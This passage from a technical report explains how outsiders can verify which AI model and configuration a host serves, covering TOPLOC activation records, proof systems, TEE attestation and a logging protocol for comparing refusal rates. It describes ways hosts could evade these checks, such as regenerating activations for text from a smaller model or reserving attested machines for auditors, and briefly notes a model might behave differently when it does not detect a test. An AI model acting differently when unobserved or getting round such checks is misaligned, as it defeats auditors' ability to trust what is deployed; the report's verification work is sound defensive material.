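Some proof systems also require trust in a setup step that uses secret numbers, because anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs. *NanoZK* (2026), which proves a model's calculation one layer at a time, avoids such a setup.

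*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method that saves time by checking only part of the calculation. The host puts all the intermediate values of a run into a Merkle tree, which takes 5.8 milliseconds. It then reveals the values and weights along a path through the network, and the checker recalculates the values in about 12 milliseconds. A host that cheated elsewhere in the calculation could pass a single check, and each check reveals some of the weights.

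### TOPLOC

If the checker has the weights, the host can record some of the model's intermediate results for the checker to recalculate, instead of giving a strict proof. An ordinary hash of these results wouldn't work, because rounding differences between two GPUs would change it completely. TOPLOC, from the company Prime Intellect, uses a record that tolerates these differences.

For every token, the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B produces 4,096 numbers, called activations. Every 32 tokens, the host records the 128 largest, which rounding affects least. To save space, it stores them as the coefficients of a polynomial. Suppose it recorded only two activations, 7 at position 3 and 11 at position 5. The line $y=2x+1$ passes through both points, so the host sends 2 and 1. A checker running the same model also finds its largest activations at positions 3 and 5, puts these positions into the formula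 and gets 7 and 11, which match its own values. A different model might have its largest activations at positions 2 and 9. The formula gives 5 and 19 there, which are unlikely to match that model's values. The real record takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens.

Checking a text is much faster than generating it, because a model can process a finished text all at once instead of one token at a time. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) reports that checking is up to 100 times faster.

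TOPLOC rejects an answer if more than 38 of the 128 activations differ in their exponent, which gives a number's rough size. When the model and prompt were unchanged, runs on different GPUs and software had at most 28 such mismatches. Adding a hidden system prompt that told the model to praise tacos caused at least 67 mismatches, and using a different model caused at least 125. However, TOPLOC separated 16-bit from 8-bit arithmetic by only a small margin, and Ong and colleagues expect slight fine-tuning to be hard to detect.

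TOPLOC also has a serious gap, which its paper acknowledges. A host can generate an answer with a small model, then run the finished text through the large model once to get the right activations. The record passes even though the large model generated none of the text. To close the gap, the checker also has to test whether the large model would have been likely to produce those words, as Karvonen and colleagues did when they compared hosts of Llama 3.1 8B. *INTELLECT-2*, a project that trained a model on computers its organisers didn't control, combined TOPLOC with a separate check of this kind. It could check batches at random and penalise bad ones, which gave contributors a reason to be honest about all of them.

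| Method | What a valid result proves | Cost | Largest model | Cooperation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight hash | Two sets of files are identical | Reading the files once | No practical limit | The developer publishes the hash |
| Attestable Audits | Attested software ran the hashed weights, if the hardware is sound | 48 times the price of a GPU in the prototype | 8 billion weights, at 4 bits | Developer, host and chip vendor |
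| South and colleagues | The hashed weights give this answer, within rounding | 46 minutes per token for 250,000 weights | 1.1 million weights | Whoever holds the weights makes the proofs |
| zkLLM | The committed weights give this answer, with some functions approximated | About 13 minutes for 2,048 tokens | 13 billion weights | Whoever holds the weights makes the proofs |
| *Sable* | The same, with every rounding step exact | Roughly 31–48 seconds for 2,000 tokens | 32 billion weights | The same, without secrecy for the weights |
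| TOPLOC | Someone ran the named model over this text | 258 bytes per 32 tokens and one fast run by the checker | 70 billion weights | The host records activations; the checker has the weights |

### A protocol for a developer and a checker

Suppose again that a developer reports a 95% refusal rate and a checker measures 85%. They could have made this gap much easier to explain with some preparation.

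Before any testing, the developer lists the parts of the configuration: the root of the weights, the hashes of the system prompt, the classifiers and the serving software, and the sampling settings. It adds a long random number to any short secret before hashing it, because otherwise an outsider could guess the secret by hashing likely candidates. Then it signs the list and puts it in a public log. This doesn't yet prove that the list is complete or that the developer will release this configuration. But if the developer logs five lists and later mentions only one, everyone can see the other four.

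The checker chooses the tests, such as a set of 400 harmful requests, only after the list is public. The checker logs a hash of the requests and the grading program, so neither side can change the test after seeing the results. The hash doesn't make the test a good one, and it can't show whether the developer trained the model on similar requests.

Each side then runs the test in a TEE, preferably on chips from different vendors. The requests stay encrypted, so the developer can run the test without reading them. Each TEE logs the start of every run, which prevents anyone from running the test ten times and reporting only the best score. When a run ends, the TEE signs the list's hash, the test's hash, the score and the root of a Merkle tree of all the answers. Attestable Audits publishes only a total score, whereas the tree used here also lets the two sides open one disputed answer and keep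 the other 399 sealed.

If the true refusal rate is 90%, the difference between two runs of 400 requests has a standard error of about 2.1 points. A gap of 10 points is nearly five times that, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. If the signed lists differ, the two sides tested different configurations. If the lists match but the grading programs differ, the two sides most likely used different rules for what counts as a refusal. If everything matches, they should look for a serving fault like Anthropic's compiler error of 2025, which appeared only with certain batch sizes. The signatures can't prove that the chips worked correctly, or that the model behaves the same way when it doesn't detect a test.

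After release, the checker opens an ordinary customer account and asks the endpoint for an attestation. The request includes a new random number, which the report has to repeat, so the host can't send an old report. Schnabl and colleagues leave this detail out of their protocols but say that a real system needs it. If the hashes in the report match those on the list, the checker has reached the tested configuration. The report will also show whether the public version has an extra classifier.

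An attestation report proves nothing about other customers' requests. A host could keep a few attested machines for customers who ask for a report and serve everyone else from cheaper ones. Attaching a report to every response would make that much harder, because any customer could then notice a missing or different report. A router outside the TEE can also drop a request before it arrives, so the checker should count requests that get no answer.

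When the developer changes the model, it logs a new list, and the entries that differ show which tests to repeat. If the weights have changed, the two roots don't show how the new weights came from the old ones. Proofs of training might eventually show how, and *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proposes one for large language models.

A developer could adopt part of this protocol without special hardware. The developer could save the answers from its own pre-release tests, with logprobs if possible, publish the root of the collection and give the collection to a third party. On launch day, a checker could send some of the same prompts to the public endpoint and compare the new answers with the saved ones using a two-sample test. The checker would have to trust that the saved answers came from the tested model, and the comparison could miss small changes. But it would give outsiders a pre-release reference,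 which they now lack for closed models.
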